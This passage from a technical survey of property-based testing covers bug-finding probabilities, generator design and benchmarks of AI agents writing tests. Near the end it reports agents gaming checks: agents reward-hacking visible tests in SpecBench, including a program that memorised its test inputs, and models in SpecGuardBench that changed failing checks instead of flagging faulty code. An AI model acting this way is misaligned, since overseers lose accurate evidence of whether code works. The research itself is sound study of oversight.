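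### The chance of finding a bug

Suppose that a fraction p of the generator's inputs triggers a bug and that the property detects the bug whenever this happens. One random input misses the bug with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding it is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The faulty quicksort fails whenever a list contains a repeat. If the generator draws five integers uniformly from 0 to 9, the chance that all five differ is 10/10 × 9/10 × 8/10 × 7/10 × 6/10, or about 0.30, so the chance of a repeat, p, is about 0.70. With a wider range, repeats become much rarer.

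| Range of the five integers | p | Chance that 100 lists find the bug | Lists needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 0.70 | almost 100% | 3 |
| 0 to 999 | 0.01 | 63% | about 300 |
| 0 to 999,999 | 0.00001 | 0.1% | about 300,000 |

Uniform draws from a wide range rarely repeat a value, so many libraries favour small and repeated values instead. In a sample run in the Hypothesis documentation, the first four integers are 0, 18588, 672780074 and −32616. A uniform draw from a range that wide would almost never include 0. The exact formula no longer applies if a library adjusts its draws as it goes, but a bug that few inputs trigger is still hard to find. Keles, Shi and colleagues chose smaller integer ranges for QCheck, an OCaml library, because its default range was too wide to trigger bugs that depend on two values being equal.

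### What a passing run shows

The same arithmetic shows what a tester can conclude when every input passes. If 3% of the generator's inputs violated the property, 100 independent inputs would all pass only about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. After 100 passes, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. For n passes, the upper bound is the value of p that solves:

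(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After ten thousand passes, the bound is 0.03%, and reaching a bound of one in a million takes three million passes.

The bound applies only to the distribution of inputs that the test used. Suppose the faulty quicksort passes on 100 lists of five integers below a million. The conclusion that fewer than 3% of such lists fail is correct, since the true figure is 0.001%. But if a school then uses the function to sort the ages of thirty pupils in a class, it will fail practically every time. (For a few computations, such as matrix multiplication, a random check can limit the chance of accepting a wrong answer on any input at all.)

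The bound also covers only failures that the property detects. The faulty quicksort would pass three million tests of "the output is sorted", but the resulting bound of one in a million would not limit how often numbers go missing from the output.

### Why generators miss bugs

A generator can miss a bug because its range is too narrow, as well as because it is too wide. In PBT-Bench, where AI agents write property-based tests for Python libraries with planted bugs, one agent's text generator left out the control characters needed to trigger the bug. Running more inputs would not have helped, because the generator could never produce one that exposed it.

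The sizes of the inputs matter too. *Tuning Random Generators* (Tjoa, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a natural way to generate a list by repeatedly choosing, with equal probability, whether to stop or add another element. Half of the resulting lists are empty and a quarter have one element, so three quarters of them cannot contain a repeat. Even with numbers from 0 to 9, only about 7% of these lists would trigger the quicksort bug, compared with 70% of five-element lists.

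A filter can also remove the very inputs that matter. A programmer who found repeated numbers inconvenient might add this line to the quicksort test:

```python
assume(len(set(xs)) == len(xs))
```

In Hypothesis, `assume` discards any input that doesn't meet its condition. This call discards every list with a repeated element, so the permutation property can no longer fail. Jing and colleagues found a similar mistake in a test that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for a library of sorted lists. The test discarded every query that was already in the list, and the bug affected only those queries. In their sample of bugs missed by agents that were told to write property-based tests, misused filters and badly chosen ranges each accounted for 31% of the misses.

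Even a reasonable filter can make a test miss bugs. Naziri and colleagues describe a test that sends generated queries to the database PostgreSQL and discards any that the server rejects. The test therefore needs no exact rule for which queries are valid, but it cannot detect when the server wrongly rejects a valid one.

Inputs that constrain each other usually need a custom generator. For example, JAX, a library for numerical computing, has a function that averages data within groups of devices, and every device must belong to exactly one group. A random list of groups would usually leave some devices out or include them twice. Naziri and colleagues describe a generator that draws one group label for each device and groups devices with the same label, so every result is valid.

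Programmers can also adjust how often a generator makes each choice, but it is hard to predict how a change will affect the whole distribution of inputs. Tjoa and colleagues built a system that calculates how the inputs depend on the weights of the random choices, then automatically adjusts the weights to produce inputs that are both varied and valid. They tried it on a generator of small programs in which every expression should have a consistent type. Before tuning, 66% of the programs were ill-typed and another 25% had type Boolean. Afterwards, neither ill-typed programs nor any single type made up more than 0.5%. Across their benchmarks, tuning for variety and validity made bug finding 3.1 to 7.4 times faster.

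A programmer may also want to be certain what a generator can produce. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, in which programmers can run a generator and also prove facts about that same generator's distribution.

### Comparing generators with planted faults

Calculating p is easy for the quicksort bug because its cause is known. For unknown bugs, researchers can plant faults and measure how often each generator finds them. Etna, a platform by Keles, Shi and colleagues, does this with hand-picked mutants. Each task pairs a mutant with a property that it violates, so a miss is due to the search, not a weak property. By default, a generator gets ten trials of 60 seconds, and it solves the task only if it finds the fault in all ten.

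One experiment compared a hand-written generator that produces only valid inputs with three naive methods that follow only the structure of the data type and rely on the test to discard invalid inputs. It used four Haskell programs: two kinds of search tree and two small programming languages.

| Method | How it produces inputs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written QuickCheck generator | valid inputs, at random | 100% |
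| LeanCheck | all inputs in a fixed order, starting with small ones | 82% |
| Naive QuickCheck generator | inputs of the right type, at random | 74% |
| SmallCheck | all inputs in a fixed order, reaching large ones sooner | 35% |

The naive QuickCheck generator failed on 43 of the 167 tasks. The hand-written QuickCheck generator was significantly faster on 83 of the 124 tasks that both solved.

Systematic inputs sometimes work better than random ones. LeanCheck, which is systematic, solved 13 tasks that the naive QuickCheck generator did not, and in 10 of those QuickCheck found the fault in only some trials. SmallCheck is also systematic, but its first thousand trees included some with ten nodes, and only 1% of the thousand were valid search trees. LeanCheck's first thousand had at most four nodes each, and 13% were valid. SmallCheck's results also depended on the order of a property's arguments,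 which most programmers would ignore. It solved 17 more tasks when the properties took their trees as the last arguments instead of the first.

Keles, Shi and colleagues ran tests with search trees of 3 to 30 nodes and found that small trees were generally enough, although testers often prefer large inputs because each one exercises more of the program. For some faults, larger trees made the search much slower. One mutant, for example, could delete a key only if it was at the root of the tree. The test deleted two keys in both orders and compared the results. It could detect the fault only if one key was at the root and the other moved to the root after the first deletion, which is less likely in a larger tree.

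QuickCheck made this worse by drawing the tree and the keys independently. A generator that sometimes picked its keys from the tree would produce related inputs more often. Keles, Shi and colleagues advise testers to prefer properties with fewer inputs and, when a property needs several, to write generators that account for how they interact.

However, generators can be very difficult to write by hand. Keles, Shi and colleagues note that a good generator of well-typed programs can be a significant research result. One alternative is to derive the generator automatically from a formal definition of a valid input. In a separate experiment in Rocq, a language for writing proofs, they tried this on red-black trees, which have stricter rules than ordinary search trees. The derived generator missed 10 tasks, a generator based only on the data type missed 23, and the hand-written one missed none.

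Another approach is to change earlier inputs and keep the changed inputs that reach new parts of the code. The researchers tried this on a security program for which random inputs were almost never valid. The fuzzers that worked this way solved roughly 30 tasks in at least one of ten trials, but fewer than 10 tasks in all ten, so a single run in which one of these fuzzers found no faults would be weak evidence that there were none.

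## How much more properties catch than example tests

Etna's experiments compare generators while keeping the property the same. Other researchers have compared property-based tests with example tests on the same faults. Their results range from property-based tests catching about fifty times as many faults per test to no difference, largely because some studies compare single tests, some compare whole sets of tests, and some compare AI agents working from different prompts.

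### Mutants caught per test

Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, collected 426 Python programs that use Hypothesis and counted how many mutants the tests caught in 40 of them. The average property-based test caught about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test, which checks one small part of a program, usually on a fixed example.

This doesn't mean one property-based test could replace fifty unit tests. A programmer may write a unit test for a single narrow case and dozens more for the other cases. If a project had fifty unit tests for each property-based test, and no two tests caught the same mutant, both groups would catch the same number of mutants. An average per test also doesn't show how many mutants only the property-based tests would catch, which someone deciding whether to add them needs to know.

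Tests that look for exceptions, check whether a collection includes an item, or check types were over 19 times more effective at finding mutants than other kinds of property-based test. This is surprising because these are mostly weak properties. A type check, for instance, accepts almost any wrong answer of the right type. A likely explanation is that many mutants break a program crudely, for example by making a function return nothing, so even a weak check fails once an input reaches the changed line. But a type check would not catch the wrong version of `remove_duplicates`, which still returns a list of integers.

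Ravi and Coblenz also varied the number of inputs and found that 76% of the mutants the tests caught were caught within the first 20. That is a good reason to run a short test after every edit, but not to stop at 20 inputs. By the detection formula, a bug that one input in a thousand triggers has only a 2% chance of appearing in the first 20. The 76% also leaves out any bug that the tests never caught.

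### Turning example tests into properties

Glock, Bauer and Pinzger (2025), in *Teralizer*, come close to measuring how much of the advantage comes from running more inputs without changing the programmer's idea of what to test. They use a tool that converts Java unit tests into property-based tests.

The simplest example in the Teralizer paper is a function `abs`, which returns the absolute value of an integer, with a unit test that `abs(0)` is 0. Teralizer follows the program's path through the code for this input and records the condition that an input must meet to take the same path (x ≥ 0) and the output in terms of the input (x). It then uses both to write a test that draws non-negative integers and checks that `abs(x)` equals x. If a later edit changes the condition in the code from x ≥ 0 to x = 0, `abs(5)` returns −5. The unit test still passes, but the new test fails.

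The gains across whole test suites were small. Glock and colleagues converted unit tests written by EvoSuite, an automatic test generator, into property tests. On a benchmark of mostly numeric programs, the share of mutants caught rose from 48–52% to 52–55%. On utility methods from Apache Commons, a set of Java libraries, it rose from 57–58% to 58–59%. The Apache developers' own tests already caught 80.35% of the mutants, and converting them added only 0.05 to 0.07 percentage points. On this code, having people write the examples raised the share caught far more than generating extra inputs did.

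Part of the reason is that each new test follows the same path through the code as the old one, so it never reaches code that the examples missed. Teralizer also derives its formulas from the current code, so, like ClassInvGen's invariants, they are better at catching faults introduced later than faults already present. If `abs` had contained the faulty condition from the start, the new test would have run only on 0 and passed.

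Teralizer also rarely works on real projects. It completed the whole process for only about 11 of 632 Java projects (1.7%), mainly because its analysis supports few data types and the prototype could not interpret much of the code. A person or model writing properties from documentation avoids both problems, but the properties may be wrong.

### Two sets of tests by the same model

Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, used Claude Sonnet 4 to write property-based tests and example tests for 16 small programs with known bugs. The programs came from the standard solutions supplied with HumanEval, which were not written by a model. Twenty-one of those solutions fail on a larger set of tests called HumanEval+. The researchers kept the 16 whose bugs involved edge cases, such as zero, very large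 inputs or unusual structures, and dropped five with ambiguous specifications.

The property-based tests found 11 of the 16 bugs, and so did the example tests. Nine bugs were the same, so the two sets together found 13. The four bugs that only one set found show what made the difference:

| Program | Found by | Why the other tests missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | properties | the examples stopped at the 35th number, and the program became too slow only beyond that |
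| Checking the case of dictionary keys | properties | no example had the right arrangement of keys |
| Replacing spaces with underscores | examples | the generator never produced a string with two spaces at the end |
| Choosing a value by whether n is prime | examples | every generator started at 1, and the program was wrong for zero and negative numbers |

In all four cases, the difference was in the inputs. The property for the Fibonacci program required only that the result not be negative, a very weak check. It found the bug because its generator produced inputs up to 100 and the program ran out of time. An example test with an input of 100 would have found it too.

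The tie is weak evidence that the two kinds of test are equally good. A statistical test found no significant difference, but an experiment with only 16 programs could easily miss a real one. Before counting, Tanaka and colleagues removed 48 of 468 example tests and 7 of 146 property-based tests because they were faulty. The remaining example tests outnumbered the property-based tests about three to one but found the same number of bugs. So property-based tests can find clearly more bugs per test without finding more overall, which matters when interpreting the ratio of fifty.

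### Planted bugs in forty libraries

Jing and colleagues' PBT-Bench is much larger, with 365 planted bugs in 100 problems from 40 Python libraries. In each problem, an AI agent receives a library, its documentation and its existing tests, which all pass despite the bugs, and then writes new tests. A bug counts as found if at least one new test fails on the faulty library and passes after the researchers remove that bug. Recall is the share of a problem's bugs that the agent finds, averaged over the problems.

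Jing and colleagues compared two prompts. In the open-ended prompt, they asked agents to write a test that fails on the current library and would pass after a fix. This prompt did not mention properties, and no agent given it used Hypothesis, so all the resulting tests were example tests. In the property-based prompt, they required Hypothesis, listed useful kinds of property, and asked agents to cover everything in the documentation with at least five tests, without hunting for a particular bug.

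| Model | Recall, open-ended | Recall, property-based | Change in points | Tool calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% | +41.9 | 21 → 42 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | +24.5 | 27 → 45 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 54.3% | +22.9 | 30 → 48 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% | +20.3 | 51 → 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | +6.7 | 43 → 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% | +6.6 | 45 → 34 |
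| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% | +5.5 | 57 → 89 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | −3.2 | 62 → 51 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | −8.0 | 33 → 32 |

The median change is about 7 points. The differences for Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek are small enough to be due to chance, but Grok's loss probably isn't.

With the open-ended prompt, Opus 4.8 found at least one bug in 97% of the problems, although the table makes it look like one of the weakest testers until it gets the property-based prompt. It found all the bugs in only 12% of the problems, and wrote an average of two tests per problem, compared with 22 under the property-based prompt. The open-ended prompt included a note that there might be several issues and that the agent should try to cover as many as possible, but its main instruction was to write "a test".

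With the property-based prompt, Sonnet 4.6 found every bug in 67% of the problems, up from 43% with the open-ended prompt. But the share in which it found at least one bug fell from 98% to 93%, a trade-off that is not visible in average recall. One bug is enough for an overseer who only wants to know whether to send the code back, so Sonnet did slightly worse with properties for that purpose.

The two kinds of test also found different bugs. Sonnet's property-based tests found 317 of the 365 bugs in at least two of three runs, and adding its example tests brought the total to 347. An agent can use both kinds, and doing so worked best here, as it did in Tanaka and colleagues' experiment.

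There were two bugs that no model detected reliably. One is in bidict, a library for dictionaries that work in both directions. When a program updates such a dictionary with the contents of another, the library should merge them, but the planted bug makes it replace the old contents. Once a test performs this kind of update, about 70% of random inputs expose the bug. Almost no agent wrote such a test, so more random inputs would not have helped.

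### Which part of the prompt helped

The property-based prompt changed several things at once, so Jing and colleagues tried a shorter version. It kept Hypothesis, the requirement to generate inputs and the instruction to cover the specification. It dropped the list of property kinds, the target of five tests and the step-by-step template.

On problems that Opus 4.8 attempted under all three prompts, its recall was 39.3% with the open-ended prompt, 80.8% with the short one and 81.0% with the full one. The model evidently knew how to write properties without the list. Jing and colleagues think the instruction to cover the whole specification was probably what mattered, because Opus had been stopping too soon. But the short prompt introduced both that instruction and Hypothesis, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Nobody has tested a prompt to cover the whole specification with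 example tests. The 42-point gain is therefore for thorough property-based testing over two quick examples, and how much of it comes from the properties is unknown.

The results differed for other models. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 18 points from the short prompt and another 7 from the full one, so it seems to have benefited from the list of properties or the template. DeepSeek V3.2 fell 14 points with the short prompt, largely because it failed to produce a test file in 22% of attempts. For Sonnet 4.6, neither step made a significant difference.

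### How the tests failed

Jing and colleagues also took 20 missed bugs per model under each prompt, for every model except Opus 4.8, and sorted them by cause.

| Why the test missed the bug | Open-ended | Property-based |
|---|---|---|
| The assertion was wrong, so the test failed on the fixed library too | 59% | 21% |
| The test used a few fixed inputs that didn't trigger the bug | 32% | 0% |
| A filter discarded the inputs that would have triggered it | 0% | 31% |
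| The generator's range was wrong | 0% | 31% |
| The test used the faulty library to work out the expected answer | 8% | 14% |
| Other causes | 1% | 4% |

The two prompts led to errors that would look quite different to an overseer. A wrong assertion causes a false alarm, which wastes time but gets someone's attention. The open-ended prompt may have encouraged wrong assertions, because the agent had to confirm that its test failed, and a test with a wrong expected value fails. A bad filter or range lets the test pass, so the overseer sees a general-looking property that passed on 200 inputs, with no sign that the important inputs were missing.

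These results may not apply to the newest models. The original eight models came out between November 2025 and April 2026, and Opus 4.8 is the only newer one with a score. Its recall was 78.6%, and running it in a different agent program, Claude Code, did not improve that. Jing and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's Codex, but it produced no test file in three pilot runs, so the study has no results for any OpenAI model. The study also does not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Opus 5.5.

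### Selected bugs and unequal effort

A recall of 81% on PBT-Bench applies only to the kinds of bugs in the benchmark, and properties might catch a different share of the bugs in ordinary software. Jing and colleagues accepted a bug only if it broke a documented rule, a Hypothesis test could express that rule, and certain inputs triggered the bug every time. They note that many real bugs don't qualify, including faults in how a screen looks, the state of a database, or the order of network messages.

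The researchers also selected for difficulty by running Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1 once on each candidate problem, and dropping or redesigning the problem if both models found every bug. These trial runs apparently used the open-ended prompt. If so, the process removed problems on which example tests had done especially well, which may explain some of the later gain from properties, at least for those two models. The researchers also avoided the central encoding and decoding functions of libraries, because round-trip properties would have caught bugs there too easily. That choice would tend to lower the gain from properties.

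Mutants have a different bias because a tool creates them through small mechanical edits, such as replacing > with ≥. Glock and colleagues point to evidence that test suites that catch more mutants also tend to catch more real faults, so the measure is useful. But these edits don't reproduce the errors a model makes when it misreads a request, as it did when it kept one copy of each number in the opening example. None of these experiments shows how often properties catch such misunderstandings.

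The models' effort also differed between the two prompts. All six models that made more tool calls with the property-based prompt gained recall, while two of the three that made fewer lost recall. Nine models is a small sample, but this pattern suggests that part of the benefit may come from working longer. Opus 4.8 cost about $0.57 per problem with the open-ended prompt and $1.55 with the property-based one. The property-based tests also ran on 200 inputs each. A fairer comparison would give both kinds of test the same budget, but a prompt may be worth using simply because it gets an agent to spend an extra dollar on testing.

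### From bugs found to better oversight

PBT-Bench's recall is an imperfect guide to whether an overseer should accept a piece of code, because it ignores false alarms. If an agent writes 22 tests and one of them catches a bug, the bug counts as found, even if five others fail for no good reason. The researchers can pick out the useful test by running the tests on the fixed library, but an overseer has no fixed library. By contrast, when people hunt for bugs in released software, as *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) reports, they can check how many alarms are real but not how many bugs the tests missed.

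*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of error, missing faulty code and rejecting correct code. Zhong, Chen and colleagues criticise PBT-Bench because its tests only have to accept one correct version of the code, and might reject another that is equally correct. In SpecGuardBench, an agent receives a single requirement and some code, and writes general checks along with the inputs to run them on. The benchmark then runs the checks on a correct version, a faulty version that the project's existing tests miss, and at least one alternative that differs from the correct version but still meets the requirement.

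Four newer agents caught the faulty version in 65% to 82% of 291 tasks. They also rejected acceptable code in 15% to 27% of tasks, and got every verdict right in only 45% to 63%. Ranking them only by bugs caught would have been misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol caught the fault in 82% of tasks and GLM-5.3 in 74%, but GPT-5.6 Sol also raised more false alarms, and the two got almost the same share of tasks entirely right.

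Zhong and colleagues disagree with Jing and colleagues about the main weakness. In PBT-Bench, most of the sampled misses under the property-based prompt happened because the tests did not find an input that exposed the fault. Zhong and colleagues took checks that had missed a fault and reran them on inputs known to expose it. For Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the checks still missed about three quarters of these faults, so better inputs alone would not have helped much. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the checks caught about two thirds of them. The models and tasks differ, and poor inputs and weak checks are probably both real problems.

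The experiment closest to an overseer's position used 100 of the tasks. The agent wrote its checks while looking at correct code in one condition and the faulty version in the other, without knowing which it had. The table shows how often the checks rejected the code the agent saw.

| Agent's model | Rejected the code when it was correct | Rejected the code when it was faulty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4% | 78% |
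| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15% | 67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4% | 33% |

Suppose one change in ten is faulty, and an overseer accepts every change that passes the checks. About 2.5% of the accepted changes would be faulty with GPT-5.6 Sol's checks, and about 7% with Claude Opus 5's. A drop from 10% to 7% is not a large improvement for the effort. The existing tests had missed every fault in this benchmark, so these faults are unusually hard to catch, and the checks might do better on ordinary mistakes.

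Claude Opus 5 caught 66% of the faults when it wrote its checks from correct code, twice as many as when it saw the faulty code. When the code failed their checks, both Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always concluded that the checks were wrong. Changing a check until the code passes is sensible if the code is right, but it can remove the only evidence of a fault.

Passing a check may be weaker evidence that code works if the agent could see the check while writing the code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents visible tests for each feature of a large program and held back tests that combined the features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs did much worse on the held-out ones, and the gap tended to grow with program size. Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent optimises for the score instead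 of the user's goal. Some cases clearly fit, such as a supposed compiler that had memorised the test inputs. In others, the agent may simply have failed to make the features work together.

Both kinds of tests in that study were fixed in advance, so it doesn't show what difference property-based tests would have made. Generated inputs should catch a program that has memorised its tests, because most of them will be new. They would catch few of the failures that occur only when features are combined, unless someone had written a property that combined those features. An agent could still tailor its code to a property it can see, though the property would be harder to satisfy by memorising answers.

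Held-out tests can be wrong as well. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that judges agents' bug fixes by tests taken from the original fix. Two language models flagged 23% of its tasks because the tests required details missing from the task description. After Aggarwal relaxed those tests, 61% of the 2,186 failed fixes on the flagged tasks passed. A failed test therefore does not always mean that the code is faulty, although Zhao and colleagues say that their held-out tests add no requirements to the specification.

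Very little of this research involved observing an overseer at work. One exception is a user study of TiCoder, a tool that lets users choose the tests that match what they meant. To measure the benefit of properties directly, researchers would have to give people a mix of correct and faulty changes, give some of them example tests and others properties, allow both groups the same time, and count the wrong decisions. None of the comparisons of properties with example tests described above did this.

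## Who writes the properties

In most of the experiments described so far, a language model wrote the checks. The user could write them instead, or someone could take them from existing documents and tests. The choice matters because a property can't catch a misunderstanding that its author shared.

| Author | Information available | Main cost | Errors it may share with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
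| The user | what the request was supposed to mean | time and skill | cases that the user forgot both times |
| The model that wrote the code | the request, the code and its own earlier reasoning | some extra computing | misreadings of the request, and faults copied from the code |
| A second model | the request, plus the code if someone supplies it | some extra computing | misreadings common to both models |
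| Existing documents and tests | what people wrote down earlier | finding them and turning them into properties | mistakes in the documents, if the code follows them too |

The user's time is usually the largest cost. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.55 per problem in PBT-Bench, which would pay for perhaps a minute or two of a programmer's time.

Documents are most useful when people wrote them before the code. A prompt in *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) tells an agent to confirm that a property is claimed in the code, and to rule out mathematical properties that the agent assumed. For an established library, this should prevent many false alarms. But if a model has just written the code, it probably wrote the comments too, and they may contain the same misreading as the code.

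### One misreading in both the code and the property

Lahiri gives another ambiguous request: find the shared elements from two lists. For [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], the answer could be [2] or [2,2]. Suppose the user wants each shared number once, but the model assumes that repeats should stay. It might write this function and test:

```python
def common(a, b):
    remaining = Counter(b)
    result = []
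    for n in a:
        if remaining[n] > 0:
            result.append(n)
            remaining[n] -= 1
    return result

small_lists = st.lists(st.integers(0, 9))

@given(small_lists, small_lists)
def test_common(a, b):
    # each number occurs as often as in the list that has fewer of it
    assert Counter(common(a, b)) == Counter(a) & Counter(b)
```

For [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], the function skips the 1, which is not in the second list, and keeps both 2s. The property requires exactly two 2s, because each list has two. The user wanted [2], but the test passes on this pair and every other pair Hypothesis could generate.

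This is a good test of the wrong requirement. If the model had forgotten the line that subtracts 1, the function would return [2,2] for the lists [2,2] and [2], and the test would catch it because the generator draws from a narrow range, which makes repeats common. The property would also be good at rejecting mutants of the function, but one of the mutants it rejected might return each shared number once, which is what the user asked for.

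A second model might choose the other reading and write a property that fails, but the failure would only show that the models disagree. Someone would still have to ask the user which reading was right.

### Writing a property compared with solving the task

In *PGS*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this kind of repeated mistake a "cycle of self-deception". They argue that properties can break the cycle because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. One of their examples is splitting a number into prime factors. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes a search, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication and a test that both numbers are prime. A model that writes a faulty search could still write a correct check.

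They tested the argument on 100 programming-contest problems from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench, using a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Difficulty | Problems | Solved the problem | Wrote a valid, distinguishing property | Same, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 90.6% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Medium | 34 | 67.6% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| Hard | 34 | 32.4% | 76.5% | 88.2% |
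| All | 100 | 63.0% | 87.0% | 93.0% |

He and colleagues call the 63.0% figure generation accuracy and the 87.0% figure verification accuracy. Verification accuracy is the share of problems for which the model wrote a valid property that distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones, not the share of faulty programs that the properties detected. The last column shows the result after the researchers discarded properties that contradicted the sample answers supplied with each problem, so that result depends on having some answers known to be right.

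The two accuracies use different standards. A program had to pass every hidden test, while a property only had to separate a set of right solutions from a set of wrong ones. He and colleagues don't report how many solutions were in each set or how the wrong ones were wrong, though these details strongly affect whether a property passes. For example, "the output is sorted" distinguishes a correct sorting function from one that returns its input unchanged, but it accepts the faulty quicksort that loses repeated numbers.

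The percentages also don't show how often the model failed at both tasks on the same problem. An overseer most needs a good property when the code is wrong, which happened on 37 of the 100 problems. The model failed to write a distinguishing property for 13 problems. If all 13 were among the 37, the properties worked on 24 of them, or 65%. If none were, the properties worked on all 37. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated within each difficulty level, the expected figure would be about 82%. Shared errors would lower the true figure towards 65%.

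Another result in the paper is closer to what an overseer would see. On LiveCodeBench, 25.3% of the programs gave wrong answers. When the researchers inserted model-written properties as assertions, about half of these wrong answers became assertion failures, and 12.6% of the programs gave wrong answers that no property caught. The share that passed stayed at 64.4%, so the properties seem to have raised few false alarms. The misses could have come from weak properties, test inputs that didn't trigger the fault, or misreadings of the problem shared by the program and its properties. Contest problems usually have precise statements, so misreadings may be more common with everyday requests.

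### When the full property is as hard as the solution

The argument works well for factorisation because a few simple conditions fully describe a right answer. Many tasks have no such description. In one of He and colleagues' case studies, the input is a string of zeros and ones. Each move flips all the characters from the start up to some position, or from some position to the end. The task is to find the smallest total number of character flips, counting repeats, that makes all the characters equal.

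The model's properties required the cost to be zero if the characters were already equal and positive otherwise. They also required two intermediate costs to be finite, and this requirement exposed a bug on the string 0011, for which the right answer is 2. But a program that returned 3 for this string would satisfy every condition on the result. The complete property is that no series of flips has a lower cost, and checking this directly means solving the original problem.

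Sometimes a slow solution is easy to write when a fast one is hard. In another case study, players pass a ball according to fixed rules, and the program adds up the players' numbers, using a complicated shortcut to handle very large numbers of passes. The model wrote a property that simulated the game one pass at a time, for up to 100 passes, and compared its total with the program's. With three players and four passes, the shortcut gave 5 for one starting player and the simulation gave 4.

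This kind of check can find mistakes in the shortcut, but not faults that appear only after more than 100 passes. If the model had got the rules of the game wrong, the simulation would probably have contained the same error.

One example property that He and colleagues give models for sorting is `sorted(input_list) == output_list`. It is complete because it contains a full solution, Python's own sorting function. Such a property is sensible when a trusted solution exists. For a new task, a model would have to write that solution itself, so the property would be no easier to write than the code.

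### How well models write specifications

Earlier models often failed to write good properties even from clear documentation. Vikram, Sunshine and Lemieux (2023) used the documentation of 40 Python library functions in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* A later version compares GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

One of the functions, NumPy's `cumsum`, calculates running totals. According to its documentation, the result has the same size as the input, and GPT-4 turned this into an assertion. The documentation also includes a warning that rounding can make the last total differ from a separately calculated sum, so GPT-4 compared the two only for numbers without this problem.

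Other tests were written less carefully. A test of Python's `timedelta`, which represents a length of time, set no upper limit on the number of days. Python raises an error when the number is too large, so the test could fail on correct code.

Vikram and colleagues checked whether a test covered a documented property by making the function violate that property and seeing whether the test failed. GPT-4, the best of the three models, wrote correct tests for 21% of the documented properties. With its better prompt, it needed 2.4 attempts on average to produce one test that ran properly and asserted nothing false. These models are now several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

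*CODESPECBENCH* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on a harder task. The models wrote preconditions and postconditions for 2,494 self-contained programming exercises and for the functions involved in 500 real issues from SWE-bench Verified. A specification passed only if it was both sound and complete on the benchmark's tests. For the exercises, this meant accepting all of about 100 valid cases and rejecting all of about 118 invalid ones. The wrong outputs came from faulty programs by three of the tested models, including GPT-5-mini, so they were fairly realistic.

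| Model | Exercises: sound | Exercises: complete | Exercises: both | Repositories: sound | Repositories: complete | Repositories: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.0% | 59.7% | 47.0% | 19.6% | 45.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 52.8% | 46.2% | 30.8% | 53.0% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% | 46.0% | 40.5% | 37.4% | 57.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 52.4% | 40.2% | 18.8% | 58.6% | 8.6% |

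The specifications for the exercises were usually too loose, while those for the repositories more often rejected valid behaviour. The completeness scores for the repositories make the specifications look better than they are, since a specification that rejects almost everything also rejects the bug.

Many of the specifications that failed the strict scoring were nearly correct. On the exercises, Gemini 2.5 Pro's specifications accepted 94.8% of the valid cases and rejected 94.3% of the invalid ones. For GPT-5-mini and one open model, about half of the failed cases involved wrong conditions on the types or ranges of values, which could often be fixed quickly. In the repositories, a third of Claude's failures came from missing imports or undefined names. An agent that could run its specification and correct the errors would probably avoid many of these failures, as FlyCatcher's model did when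 it received error messages.

Other mistakes show how hard it is to state a requirement without tying it to one implementation. In one case, a specification relied on the private variable `_frameon`, so code that produced the same visible result in another way could have failed it.

GPT-5-mini's postconditions also varied a lot by subject. They passed for about 66% of the problems in several sorting categories, but for only 22% of those about binary search trees. Chen and colleagues attribute this to properties of a whole structure being harder to state than properties of individual outputs. Some categories may contain only a few problems, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

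Chen and colleagues conclude that specifications are much harder to write than code, which seems to contradict He and colleagues. In the repositories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote passing specifications for about 20% of the issues, compared with the 77.2% success rate Anthropic published for fixing them, probably under different conditions.

But the two papers measure different things. He et al. asked for a property that could distinguish some solutions, while Chen et al. required a specification that got every case right, including which inputs to accept. A useful property can be easier to write than the code even when a complete specification is harder. An overseer can reasonably expect a model to supply several properties that catch some errors, but not a complete specification.

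### Using the same model or a second one

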